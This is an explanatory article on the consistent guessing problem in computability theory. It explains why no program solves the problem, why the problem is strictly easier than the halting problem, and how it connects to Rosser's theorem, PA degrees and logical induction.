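# The Consistent Guessing Problem and Why It Is Easier Than the Halting Problem

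## What is the consistent guessing problem, and why can no program solve it?

The consistent guessing problem belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what computer programs can and cannot do. Given any program that returns true or false if it ever finishes, the task is to answer true if it returns true, false if it returns false, and either true or false if it runs forever. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson posed the problem under this name in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011). No program can give a correct answer in every case. The problem is still strictly easier than the halting problem, the best-known problem that no program can solve. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a proof of this on the forum LessWrong on 20 May 2024, and it also follows from older theorems of mathematical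 logic.

### Machines, halting and oracles

Logicians state such results about Turing machines, a mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol. At every step it reads one cell, then follows a finite table of rules to write a symbol, move along the tape and change its internal state. It halts if it reaches a state that the table marks as final, and otherwise keeps going. These details matter very little, and in the discussion under the 2011 post, Aaronson told readers to take "Turing machine" as any modern programming language they liked.

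A machine's table of rules is a finite text, so another machine can read it and simulate the first one step by step. A machine can also work on its own description. This English instruction shows how: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: 'Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:'". Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. A program built the same way can reconstruct its own text and pass it to another routine for analysis instead of printing it. The recursion theorem of computability theory guarantees that this always works, so a program's definition may refer to the program's own text.

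The halting problem is the task of determining whether any given Turing machine ever halts. If some program H could do this, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so H cannot exist.

A program can still solve half of the halting problem by listing every machine that halts. It runs the first machine on a list of all machines for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing the name of each machine that stops. Logicians call a set recursively enumerable, or Σ⁰₁, if a program can list its members in this way. We can't use this list to conclude that a machine runs forever, because a machine that hasn't appeared yet may appear later. No program can list the machines that run forever, because we could then solve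 the halting problem by running both programs side by side and waiting for a given machine to appear on one of the two lists.

Logicians compare problems that no program can solve by imagining an oracle, a black box that a Turing machine can consult during a computation and that may answer questions no program can. A reduction is a method for solving one problem by consulting an oracle for another. If guessing reduces to halting but halting does not reduce to guessing, then guessing is strictly easier.

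### The problem and its many solutions

In Aaronson's statement of the consistent guessing problem, the input is a description of a Turing machine M. A program that solves the problem must accept if M accepts when started on a blank tape, and reject if M rejects. If M runs forever, the program must "either accept or reject, but in any case, halt!" Accepting and rejecting here mean returning true and false. A binary machine is a Turing machine that returns true or false if it halts, but may run forever. Given a binary machine, a consistent guessing oracle returns the machine's own answer if it halts, and either true or false if it does not.

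| Machine | What happens | Halting oracle | Consistent guessing oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: check whether 7 is prime and return the result | returns true | "halts" | must answer true |
| B: check whether 9 is prime and return the result | returns false | "halts" | must answer false |
| C: search for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³; return true on finding some | runs forever, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out such numbers | "runs forever" | may answer true or false |

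An oracle may answer true for machine C even though the numbers do not exist. This answer does not show whether C halts, because the oracle would also answer true for machine A.

There are infinitely many machines like C, and an oracle may treat each of them differently, so a vast number of different oracles count as correct. They differ greatly in power. One commenter on Aaronson's post, Christopher H, imagined a traveller at a crossroads who meets three of them. For machines that never halt, one oracle always answers true, another always answers false, and the third answers arbitrarily. The traveller can solve the halting problem by asking the first two oracles about the same machine, because their answers differ exactly when the machine runs forever. The always-false oracle is also enough alone. Given any machine M, the traveller can write a new machine that runs M and returns true if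 M halts. The oracle answers true about the new machine if M halts, and false if it does not.

A solver who could pick a convenient oracle could therefore solve the halting problem immediately. Other correct oracles could encode different uncomputable information in their answers about looping machines, so a reduction to consistent guessing has to work with every correct oracle. Aaronson confirmed in the comments that this was the intended reading. The solver may assume only that the oracle gives the right answer about every machine that halts and some answer about every machine that does not.

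### Why no program can do it

Suppose a program G solves the problem, meaning that it halts with a permitted answer for every binary machine. We can then write a program N that does the following.

1. Reconstruct N's own text.
2. Run G on that text and wait for the answer.
3. Return the opposite answer.

N is a binary machine, so G must give a permitted answer about it. If G answers true, N returns false, so the only permitted answer was false. If G answers false, N returns true, so the only permitted answer was true. Both cases contradict the assumption about G, so no such program exists.

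N halts because G always answers and N then only flips the answer. In the halting problem proof, D had to loop on purpose and the contradiction was about whether D stops, whereas here it is about what N returns. Aaronson considered this argument arguably simpler than Turing's, and had set it as a midterm question that at least half the students solved. His own version does not need programs that reconstruct their own text. From a supposed solver P, he builds a machine Q that reads the description of any machine M and returns the opposite of P's guess about what M does when run on its own description. Running Q on its own description then produces the same contradiction.

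The proof also shows how any proposed solution G fails on the machine N built from it. If G gives an answer about N, the answer is wrong. If G runs forever on N, then N runs forever too, and G violates the requirement that it always answer. Without that requirement the task would be trivial, since G could run each machine and repeat its result. All the difficulty comes from the machines that run forever, even though either answer is acceptable for them.

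This argument does not rule out guessing oracles. If G were an oracle, N would have to consult it, so N would no longer be an ordinary Turing machine. The definition places no requirements on the oracle's answers about machines that consult oracles.

### A halting oracle is enough

A program with a halting oracle can easily solve the consistent guessing problem. Given a binary machine M, the program uses the oracle to check whether M halts. If M halts, the program runs M and returns its answer. If M does not halt, the program returns either true or false. This procedure always finishes with a permitted answer, so consistent guessing reduces to halting and is no harder. Aaronson noted this in a comment under the post and added that he did not see how to reduce halting to consistent guessing.

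### From guessing to Rosser's theorem

Aaronson used the problem to prove a theorem about formal theories. A formal theory F consists of axioms, which a program can list, and rules of inference. A proof in F is a finite text that a program can check, so a program can also list everything that F proves. F is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. It is sound if everything it proves is true. The theorem concerns theories strong enough to express statements about Turing machines and to verify any finite computation. For example, if M returns true after a thousand steps, F can prove this by going through the steps.

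A sound theory is always consistent, but a consistent theory may be unsound. For example, if we add the false axiom "F is inconsistent" to a sound theory F of this kind, the resulting theory is unsound but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, still consistent. The axiom is equivalent to saying that a machine searching F's proofs for a contradiction will eventually halt, when in fact it runs forever.

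Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits theories of this kind. The logician Peter Smith explains in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem* that Gödel's paper contains two versions. In the informal version, no such theory is both sound and complete. The official version replaces soundness with a technical condition called ω-consistency, which means that a theory never proves that some number lacks a property while also proving, for each number in turn, that it has the property. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that plain consistency is enough, so no such theory is both consistent and complete. Aaronson remarks that most people like to quote Gödel's theorem in this form, though Gödel's original proof does not establish it.

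The halting problem gives a quick proof of the version about sound theories. Suppose F were sound and complete. We could then decide whether a machine M halts by listing the proofs of F until one proves either "M halts" or "M never halts". We would eventually find such a proof because F is complete, and its conclusion would be true because F is sound. This would solve the halting problem, so no such F can exist.

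If F is merely consistent, one step of the argument fails. F cannot prove "M never halts" about a machine that halts, because F can also verify the run that ends, so F would be inconsistent. But F may prove "M halts" about a machine that runs forever, as the theory with the false axiom does. A program that relied on F would then give a wrong answer to the halting problem, and no finite computation would expose the error.

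Suppose F is consistent and complete, and let M be any binary machine. A program can list the proofs of F until one proves or refutes the sentence "M returns true", then answer true if the sentence is proved and false if it is refuted. The search always ends because F is complete. If M returns true, F can prove that it does, so a consistent F cannot refute the sentence, and the program answers true. If M returns false, F can prove that too, so it cannot prove the sentence, and the program answers false. If M runs forever, F may prove something false about it, but this does no harm because consistent guessing allows either answer. The program would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem. No program can, so no theory of this kind is both consistent and complete, which is Rosser's theorem.

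Rosser's own proof uses a more intricate sentence, to the effect that "For every proof of this sentence in F, there's a shorter disproof". Aaronson had worried that comparing proof lengths would have no counterpart among Turing machines. The sentence creates a symmetry between proving and disproving, and the symmetry between true and false plays the same role in the guessing problem.

The mathematics was not new in 2011. A commenter, Makoto Kanazawa, pointed out that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook *Mathematical Logic* presents Rosser's theorem in basically the same way, and Aaronson added a note to the post calling it a "popularization" of Kleene. In *A Symmetric Form of Gödel's Theorem* (1950), Kleene had already constructed two recursively enumerable sets that have no member in common and that no program can separate. To separate them, a program would have to sort every number into one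 of two bins, keeping each set entirely in its own bin. The binary machines that return true and those that return false form such a pair, and a consistent guessing oracle separates them. Kleene traced the example to Rosser's method. According to *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020), Andrei Kolmogorov saw the connection between incompleteness and inseparable sets shortly afterwards, most probably independently.

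Salehi (2012) points out in *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* that the parallel between the two problems and the two theorems is exact. The version for sound theories is equivalent to the existence of a recursively enumerable set that no program can decide, and the constructive form of Rosser's version is equivalent to the existence of an inseparable pair. Kirst and Peters (2023), in *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears*, later proved the stronger theorem by Kleene's route, and a computer has checked their proof line by line.

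### The arbitration oracle

Taylor came to the problem by a different route, in a February 2020 LessWrong post on whether observations could ever refute the claim that a black box does something no program can do. The post defined binary machines and an "arbitration oracle", which must give a machine's own answer if there is one and may answer arbitrarily if there is not. The idea was inspired by earlier work on reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Taylor's proof that no program can be an arbitration oracle is the one given above, with N defined as one minus the oracle's answer about N, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A reader, cousin_it, then pointed out that Aaronson had already described the same problem, and Taylor added a note to the post saying so. In a May 2024 post, Taylor used Aaronson's name for the problem and took up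 the question Aaronson had asked in the comments thirteen years earlier, whether guessing is as hard as halting.

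## Why can a guessing oracle not solve the halting problem?

Consistent guessing reduces to halting, so it remains to show that halting does not reduce to guessing. Such a reduction would be a single Turing machine that solves the halting problem when given any consistent guessing oracle. Taylor (2024) proved in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* that no such machine exists.

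Some correct oracles do solve the halting problem, so the proof has to consider all the correct oracles together. If an oracle answers false about every looping machine, we can decide whether M halts by asking about a version of M that returns true whenever it halts. If an oracle answers true about every looping machine, we can ask instead about a version that returns false whenever it halts.

A commenter on Aaronson's post, baz, tried to combine the two tricks into a general method. The idea was to ask the oracle about a machine that obviously loops, to learn how it answers for looping machines, and then rewrite M accordingly. baz later withdrew the idea. An oracle may answer true about one looping machine and false about another, even if the two programs behave identically but have different text, so its answer about the test machine can't be used to predict its answer about the rewritten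 M.

### Halting for machines that consult a halting oracle

Taylor's proof starts with a limit on halting oracles. A halting oracle determines whether ordinary Turing machines halt. Machines that consult the oracle can solve problems that ordinary machines cannot, so determining which of these machines halt is a different problem, which a halting oracle cannot solve.

The argument is the usual proof for the halting problem with an oracle added. Suppose a machine E with a halting oracle could decide whether any given machine with a halting oracle halts. We could then build a machine X that uses the same oracle and runs E on X's own code. X halts if E outputs "runs forever" and loops forever if E outputs "halts". E is wrong about X in both cases, so E cannot exist.

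A halting oracle can, however, decide any recursively enumerable question. For any such question, some program searches for a "yes" and halts if it finds one, and the oracle can determine whether that program halts. The question "does this machine halt when it consults a halting oracle?" is therefore not recursively enumerable, which means that no program can list all the machines for which the answer is yes.

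By contrast, the main part of the proof shows that a program can list the machines that halt no matter which consistent guessing oracle they use.

### A theory that covers every guessing oracle at once

Let M be a machine that consults an oracle about binary machines. Taylor describes M's possible runs in a theory T of propositional logic, where every variable is simply true or false and the only connectives are words such as "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). T has these variables:

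- O_N, for each binary machine N, means that the oracle answers true about N.
- R_s, for each state s of M, means that M's run reaches s.
- H means that M halts.

A "state" here must be the machine's whole configuration, which consists of the contents of the tape, the position on the tape, and the internal state from the table of rules. The internal state alone is not enough, because M's next step also depends on the symbol in the current cell, and M may return to the same internal state many times with different tape contents. The whole configuration determines the next step, except when M consults the oracle, in which case the step also depends on the oracle's answer. Each configuration can be written as a finite text, because M can have written on only finitely many cells at any moment.

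The axioms of T come in six schemas.

| Schema | When it applies | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | N halts and returns true | O_N |
| (b) | N halts and returns false | ¬O_N |
| (c) | M's next step from s is to halt | R_s → H |
| (d) | M goes from s to s′ without consulting the oracle | R_s → R_s′ |
| (e) | In s, M asks about N, then goes to s′ on true and s″ on false | (R_s ∧ O_N → R_s′) ∧ (R_s ∧ ¬O_N → R_s″) |
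| (f) | s₀ is M's starting configuration | R_s₀ |

A program can list all these axioms. It gets (c) to (f) from M's table of rules. For (a) and (b), it runs all binary machines in parallel and adds an axiom each time one of them halts. T has no axiom about the oracle's answer on a machine that runs forever, because a guessing oracle may give either answer in that case.

A model of T assigns true or false to every variable so that all the axioms are true. H is true in every model of T exactly when M halts with every consistent guessing oracle.

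Suppose first that M halts with every guessing oracle, and take any model of T. The values of the O_N variables in this model define an oracle, which is a consistent guessing oracle by schemas (a) and (b). M therefore halts with this oracle after passing through finitely many configurations s₀, s₁, …, s_n. In the model, R_s₀ is true by (f), and the variables for the later configurations are then true by (d) and (e). M halts on its next step from s_n, so H is true by (c).

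Now suppose that M runs forever with some guessing oracle. We can use this run to build a model in which H is false. We set the O_N variables to the oracle's answers and make R_s true exactly when s is a configuration in the run. Schemas (a) and (b) hold because the oracle is correct. Schema (c) holds because M never reaches a configuration from which it would halt, so R_s is false for all such configurations. Schemas (d) and (e) hold because the run contains the successor of each of its configurations, and (f) holds because the run begins at s₀.

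The last step uses the completeness theorem for propositional logic. Any sentence that is true in every model of some axioms has a finite proof from those axioms. So T proves H exactly when M halts with every consistent guessing oracle. A program can list T's axioms and therefore its proofs, and stop when it finds a proof of H, so the question of whether M halts with every such oracle is recursively enumerable.

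A finite search can cover all guessing oracles, even though there are uncountably many. A proof of H uses only finitely many axioms, so it depends on the oracle's answers about only finitely many machines. Simpson (2009), in *Degrees of Unsolvability*, proves a general lemma that gives the same result without a formal theory. For n = 1, 2, 3, ..., a program can try all 2ⁿ ways of answering about the first n binary machines. It discards those contradicted by a machine that halts within n steps, then checks whether M halts within n steps on all the others. If M halts with every guessing oracle, this check succeeds for some n.

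### An example of the search

Suppose M first asks the oracle about L, a machine that runs forever. If the oracle answers true, M halts. If it answers false, M asks about K, a machine that returns false after 1,000 steps. M then halts if the oracle answers false and loops if it answers true.

| Answer about L | Answer about K | What M does | Can a guessing oracle answer this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
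| true | M does not ask | halts | yes |
| false | false | halts | yes |
| false | true | runs forever | no, because K returns false |

A program can quickly prove from the axioms about M's own steps that M halts in the cases in the first two rows. It cannot yet prove H, because those axioms don't exclude the third row. When the program simulates K, K returns false after 1,000 steps, so the program adds the axiom ¬O_K. H now follows whether O_L is true or false, so the search finds a proof of H without the program having to discover that L runs forever. This proof confirms that M halts with every guessing oracle.

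If K also ran forever, the axiom ¬O_K would never appear. A guessing oracle could then answer false about L and true about K, and M would loop. The search for a proof of H would continue forever without revealing that M can fail to halt, because recursive enumerability guarantees only that the search will find a proof if one exists.

The same method does not work for a halting oracle, which must also answer correctly for machines that run forever. A theory describing such an oracle would need an axiom for each of these machines, and no program can list exactly those.

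### Why a reduction is impossible

Suppose the halting problem did reduce to consistent guessing. Then some machine S would answer every halting question correctly, whichever guessing oracle it used. Given any machine P that consults a halting oracle, we could build a machine P* that runs S instead of each consultation. P* would use a guessing oracle but get the same answers as P. So whichever guessing oracle P* used, it would halt if and only if P halts.

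The result about T implies that a program could list the machines P* that halt with every guessing oracle. It could then also list the machines P that halt with a halting oracle, which is impossible. So S does not exist, and consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem.

This argument needs a single machine S that works with every guessing oracle. If the right S depended on the oracle, there would be no single P* to search for. Simpson (2005), in *Some fundamental issues concerning degrees of unsolvability*, distinguishes two ways to reduce one problem to a second when both can have many solutions. In a strong or uniform reduction, which Medvedev defined in 1955, one program must turn every solution of the second problem into a solution of the first. In a weak or non-uniform reduction, which Muchnik defined in 1963, every solution of the second problem must compute a solution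 of the first, but different solutions may need different programs.

On its own, Taylor's proof rules out only a uniform reduction from halting to guessing. Each guessing oracle might still solve the halting problem by a method specific to that oracle, as the always-true and always-false oracles do. Christopher H raised this version of the question under Aaronson's post in 2011, though he suspected it was a dead end. Ruling out this possibility requires finding a guessing oracle with which every method fails.

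### Drucker's attempt and its repair

Andrew Drucker, a theoretical computer scientist, had already tried to build such an oracle in the same discussion. Aaronson had written there that if guessing turned out to be easier than halting, it would be the first "natural" problem he had seen that was harder than the computable ones but easier than halting. Drucker replied with a sketch of a proof.

Drucker planned to build a guessing oracle in stages, one for each machine that might solve the halting problem with the oracle's help. At each stage he would fix finitely many more of the oracle's answers so that the next machine would get some halting question wrong. Drucker argued that if this were impossible at some stage, the machine would be right however the oracle went on to answer. A program could then solve the halting problem without an oracle, by simulating the machine on all possible oracle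 answers until every simulation gave the same result. Since no program can solve the halting problem, every stage must succeed.

Drucker soon found a gap in the proof. A machine might never give a wrong answer but still run forever on some question when given one particular infinite sequence of oracle answers. That machine fails to solve the halting problem with that oracle, but no finite set of those answers guarantees this failure, because the machine could still halt later. The fallback argument also fails, since the simulations would never all finish.

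The repaired proof narrows down a tree of possible oracles instead of fixing answers a few at a time. It lists all binary machines, so an oracle becomes an infinite sequence of true and false. The finite sequences form a tree in which each one branches into two longer ones. The proof then removes a sequence of length n if any of the first n machines halts within n steps with an answer that differs from the sequence's. A program can check this, so the remaining tree is computable, and its infinite paths are exactly the consistent guessing oracles.

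Drucker wrote a full proof before realising that it amounted to a known theorem. Another commenter, Carl M, traced the theorem to a 1972 paper by the logicians Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare. Taylor cites Drucker's write-up as prior work, but found it hard to understand and had not checked it. Taylor offered the 2024 proof as an easier one.

### A guessing oracle too weak for halting

Logicians studying the infinite paths of computable trees had in effect answered Aaronson's question by 1960. Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare (2010) trace the early steps in *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination*. Kreisel showed that a program with a halting oracle can compute an infinite path through any infinite computable tree of true-false sequences. The program builds the path one answer at a time, always choosing a branch with infinitely many sequences above it. Shoenfield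 then proved in 1960 that each such tree has an infinite path strictly weaker than a halting oracle.

Shoenfield's idea, restated for guessing, uses pairs of oracles f and g, where f is a guessing oracle for ordinary machines and g is a guessing oracle for machines that consult f. These pairs are also the infinite paths of a computable tree, so by Kreisel's result a halting oracle can compute one such pair. No machine that consults f can compute g, for the same reason that no ordinary program can solve the ordinary guessing problem. But if a machine consulting f could solve the halting problem, then a machine consulting f could also compute this pair, including g. So f is a guessing oracle, but no machine that consults it can solve the halting problem.

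An oracle is low if the halting problem for machines that consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Jockusch and Soare proved in their 1972 low basis theorem that every infinite computable tree of true-false sequences has a low infinite path, so at least one consistent guessing oracle is low.

In the proof that Diamondstone and colleagues present, they go one by one through the machines that consult an oracle, shrinking the tree along the way. For each machine M, they consider the sequences in the remaining tree on which M does not halt within as many steps as the sequence has answers.

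1. If there are infinitely many such sequences, keep only those. M then runs forever with every path that remains.
2. If there are finitely many, leave the tree as it is. M then halts with every path that remains.

The tree is still infinite after each step, and at least one path survives all of them. Once machine M's turn is over, we know whether M halts with the surviving path, even though most of the path's answers are still open. A halting oracle can choose between the two cases because, if only finitely many sequences are left, a program can confirm this by reaching a length at which there are none. (Taylor's proof uses the same fact, that a program can confirm that M halts with every oracle under consideration.) A halting oracle can therefore work through the whole construction and decide which machines halt with the surviving path, so the path is low.

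A reader commenting on Taylor's post explained why a low guessing oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, any machine that uses a halting oracle could use the low oracle instead. A halting oracle can decide which machines halt with the low oracle, so it could then also decide which machines halt with a halting oracle. The first step of Taylor's proof shows that this is impossible. The argument rules out both uniform and non-uniform reductions.

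### No help with any fixed uncomputable set

The same limit applies to every undecidable problem, not just halting. The 1972 paper also proves that for every set C that no program can decide, there is a consistent guessing oracle with which programs still cannot decide C. Computability theorists call this cone avoidance because they picture the oracles that can compute C as a cone above it.

Diamondstone and colleagues again prove the theorem by shrinking a tree, this time to rule out one candidate machine at a time. Given a machine that might decide C with an oracle's help, they look for a number n such that, on infinitely many sequences in the remaining tree, the machine has either not yet answered about n or answered wrongly. If they find one, they keep only those sequences. With any remaining path as its oracle, the machine then either gives a wrong answer about n or runs forever. Drucker's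 first sketch missed the case where the machine runs forever.

Such an n always exists. If there were none, then for every n the machine would answer correctly on all sufficiently long sequences in the tree. A program could then decide whether n belongs to C by running the machine on longer and longer sequences in the tree until the machine gave the same answer on all those of one length. This would make C computable, contrary to assumption.

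The choice of guessing oracle has to depend on C, because every guessing oracle can compute an uncomputable set, the set of machines about which it answers true. In the 2011 discussion, Christopher H looked for a weakest guessing oracle, one that every other guessing oracle could compute, and came to think that there probably was none. Cone avoidance confirms this, since for any guessing oracle there is another that cannot compute it.

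If a yes-or-no problem has one correct answer in each case, a guessing oracle is guaranteed to be enough to solve it only if a program could solve it alone. Among problems that no program can solve alone, the oracle is guaranteed to be enough only for those that accept many different solutions, such as guessing itself and completing a formal theory.

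## What can a guessing oracle do with a formal theory?

A program with a consistent guessing oracle can compute a completion of Peano arithmetic, or of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. A completion is a consistent extension of the theory that proves or disproves every sentence in its language. Peano arithmetic consists of the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, together with mathematical induction. By Rosser's theorem, no program can compute a completion of a theory such as Peano arithmetic without an oracle.

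### Completing a theory one sentence at a time

Taylor described the construction in the February 2020 post on arbitration oracles. Let T be the theory and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … a list of all its sentences. When the program reaches φₙ, it has already accepted or rejected each earlier sentence. It then does the following.

1. Write a machine that lists all proofs from T and the earlier commitments. The machine returns true if it finds a proof of φₙ first, and false if it finds a disproof first.
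2. Ask the oracle about this machine.
3. Accept φₙ if the oracle answers true, and accept its negation ¬φₙ if the oracle answers false.

Suppose T and the earlier commitments are consistent together, so that they cannot both prove and refute φₙ. If they prove or refute it, the machine returns true or false accordingly, the oracle must give the same answer, and the program accepts whichever of φₙ and ¬φₙ already followed. If they do neither, the machine runs forever and the oracle may give either answer. Either answer preserves consistency, because adding φₙ could lead to a contradiction only if the earlier sentences refuted it, and adding ¬φₙ only if they proved it. So the commitments stay consistent with T at every stage. The finished theory is consistent too, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences and would have existed at some stage.

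Each proof search has to use the program's earlier commitments as premises, along with T. Let G be a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. If the program searched for proofs from T alone, its machines for G and ¬G would both run forever, and the oracle could answer true for both. Once the program has accepted G and uses it as a premise, its machine for ¬G quickly finds a disproof and returns false.

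A completion may contain false sentences. If it contained only true ones, we could solve the halting problem for any machine M by checking whether it contains "M halts". Some guessing oracles are too weak to solve the halting problem, so the completions they produce must contain "M halts" for infinitely many machines M that run forever. If there were only finitely many such errors, a program could correct them from a table.

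The program can also build a model of T, a collection of objects with functions and relations that satisfy the axioms. The standard method, which goes back to Leon Henkin, first adds a new name for each property that T can express, with an axiom stating that if anything has the property, the thing with that name does. The program then uses the oracle to complete this larger theory. The names serve as the objects, and a relation holds between them if the completion contains the sentence that asserts it. If the completion contains "a = b", the names a and b stand for the same object.

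### PA degrees

A completion of Peano arithmetic in turn lets us solve the consistent guessing problem, by the argument that proved Rosser's theorem. Given a binary machine M, we answer true if the completion contains the sentence "M returns true", and false if it contains the sentence's negation.

Consistent guessing and completing Peano arithmetic therefore require the same computing power. Computability theorists call these levels of power Turing degrees. Two oracles have the same Turing degree if a program with access to either one can compute the other. A PA degree is a Turing degree sufficient to compute a completion of Peano arithmetic, and therefore to guess consistently.

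The same two arguments apply to theories other than Peano arithmetic, including ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves many sentences about numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, but completing ZFC is exactly as hard as completing Peano arithmetic.

Soare (2016), in *Peano Arithmetic and Π₁⁰-Classes*, proves that several other tasks also require exactly a PA degree. One is to find an infinite path through any infinite computable tree of true-false sequences. Another is to separate any two disjoint recursively enumerable sets. A third is to assign each program a 0 or a 1 that differs from the program's output, if any, when run on its own number. A guessing oracle can do the third task by guessing the output and returning the opposite.

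According to Soare, Dana Scott established the connection with trees in 1962, and most of the other equivalences go back to Jockusch and Soare's 1972 paper. Jockusch and Soare left open whether every PA degree is the exact degree of some completion, since a powerful oracle might compute only completions weaker than itself. Robert Solovay ruled this out in unpublished work. In the proof that Soare gives, the program alternates between two kinds of stage. In the first, it completes the theory as before. In the second, it uses Rosser's method to find a sentence that the theory so far can neither prove nor refute, then accepts or rejects that sentence according to the oracle's next bit. Anyone with the finished completion can retrace the stages and recover the whole oracle.

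Some uncomputable oracles do not reach this level. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) gives the example of oracles of minimal degree, which cannot complete Peano arithmetic. These oracles are uncomputable, but everything strictly weaker than them is computable.

### Probabilities for unproved sentences

A completion assigns every sentence a definite truth value, but a reasoner without a proof may want a degree of belief instead. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. We may be unsure whether it is a 7, even though the definition of π determines the digit and we could work it out by thinking for longer. This is called logical uncertainty.

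Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty about the digit. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as the sentence it follows from, so the probability that the digit is a 7 must be 1. Probabilities are coherent with a theory if every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the theory proves that A and B are not both true.

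In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski defined coherent probabilities using a process that draws sentences at random and discards any that contradict the ones it has kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. A provable sentence never contradicts those already kept, so the process is certain to keep it eventually.

No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. A halting oracle can, by determining whether a search for a contradiction ever stops. Demski also gave a way to approximate the probabilities without an oracle. A program generates sample theories, checks each one for contradictions for a limited time, and drops the latest sentence when it finds a contradiction. The time limit grows with every sample. The share of samples that contain a given sentence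 converges to that sentence's probability, but the program cannot determine how close the share is. Quantities that a program can approximate in this way are called limit-computable.

Taylor remarked that completing a theory with a guessing oracle is essentially Demski's idea, with the halting oracle replaced by a weaker one. The resulting probabilities differ because Demski's process keeps every sentence that is consistent with the earlier ones, while a guessing oracle may reject such a sentence. The guessing oracle still produces a completion, which is a coherent assignment in which every probability is 0 or 1.

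Demski's own probabilities require a halting oracle. Suppose the process starts with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and consider the sentence "M never halts". If M halts, Peano arithmetic refutes the sentence, so its probability is 0. If M runs forever, the sentence is true and therefore consistent with Peano arithmetic. The process might draw it first, so its probability is above 0. Anyone who could calculate these probabilities to any accuracy could solve the halting problem by running M while calculating the probability ever more accurately. Eventually either M halts or the probability turns out to be positive.

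### Coherence requires exactly a guessing oracle

Coherence alone is less demanding. Suppose a program, perhaps using an oracle, can approximate probabilities coherent with Peano arithmetic to within 0.1. Given a binary machine M, it approximates the probability of "M returns true" and answers true if the result is above 0.5 and false otherwise.

| What M does | Probability of "M returns true" | Approximation | Answer |
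|---|---|---|---|
| returns true | 1 | at least 0.9 | true |
| returns false | 0 | at most 0.1 | false |
| runs forever | anything from 0 to 1 | within 0.1 of that value | true or false |

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that ends, so coherent probabilities must give that output probability 1. Rounding estimates of these probabilities to 0 or 1 therefore solves the consistent guessing problem, provided the margin of error is below 0.5, so no program can compute such estimates without an oracle. Conversely, a guessing oracle can compute a completion of Peano arithmetic, and giving the sentences in it probability 1 and all others 0 is a coherent assignment. Computing some coherent assignment is therefore exactly as hard as consistent guessing.

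### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* avoids this obstacle by requiring coherence only in the limit. Each day, a program publishes new probabilities for sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues interpret these as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow process lists the theory's theorems. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The program combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains almost nothing.

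If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 cents and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. The limiting price of a theorem must be $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in a proved sentence for less than they are worth. Similar trades force the limiting prices to be coherent.

The threshold argument therefore applies to the limiting prices, which no program can compute, but not to the prices on any particular day. The price of "M returns true" may be 90 cents today even if M eventually returns false. If a program could calculate, for each sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 10 cents of its limit, it could solve the consistent guessing problem by waiting until that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that no program can calculate how long the prices of provable sentences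 take to come close to $1.

The limiting prices for Peano arithmetic are exactly as hard to compute as the halting problem. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, so a limiting price is $0 or $1 only if the theory refutes or proves the sentence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this lets a reasoner easily assume an unsettled sentence and update on it. But non-dogmatism also means that the argument about Demski's probabilities applies to the limiting prices, so they can be used to solve the halting problem. Conversely, a halting oracle can compute them to any accuracy, since it can determine whether a price will ever again move by more than a given amount.

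Demski's approximations also become coherent in the limit. The main advantage of logical induction is that its probabilities become reasonable long before a proof is available. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* describes the problem with Demski's prior. Suppose we learn that exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have a certain property. We would expect a hard-to-check number in this range to have the property with probability 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. A logical inductor learns such frequencies. For large n, it gives a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7", as long as the digits are hard to predict.

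### Could we tell that a black box is more powerful?

Taylor studied arbitration oracles to find out whether an observer with an ordinary computer could refute false claims about what a black box can do. Taylor first considered boxes that return whole numbers. A box that answers "M halts" could also give the number of steps, which the observer could check. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that an observer receives only finitely many bits at a time. A box could answer that a looping machine halts and then output digits of the supposed number of steps forever. Taylor therefore turned to boxes that answer only yes or no.

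The claim that such a box is a consistent guessing oracle is falsifiable. If the claim is false, the box gives the wrong answer about some machine that halts, and the observer can refute the claim by running that machine until it halts.

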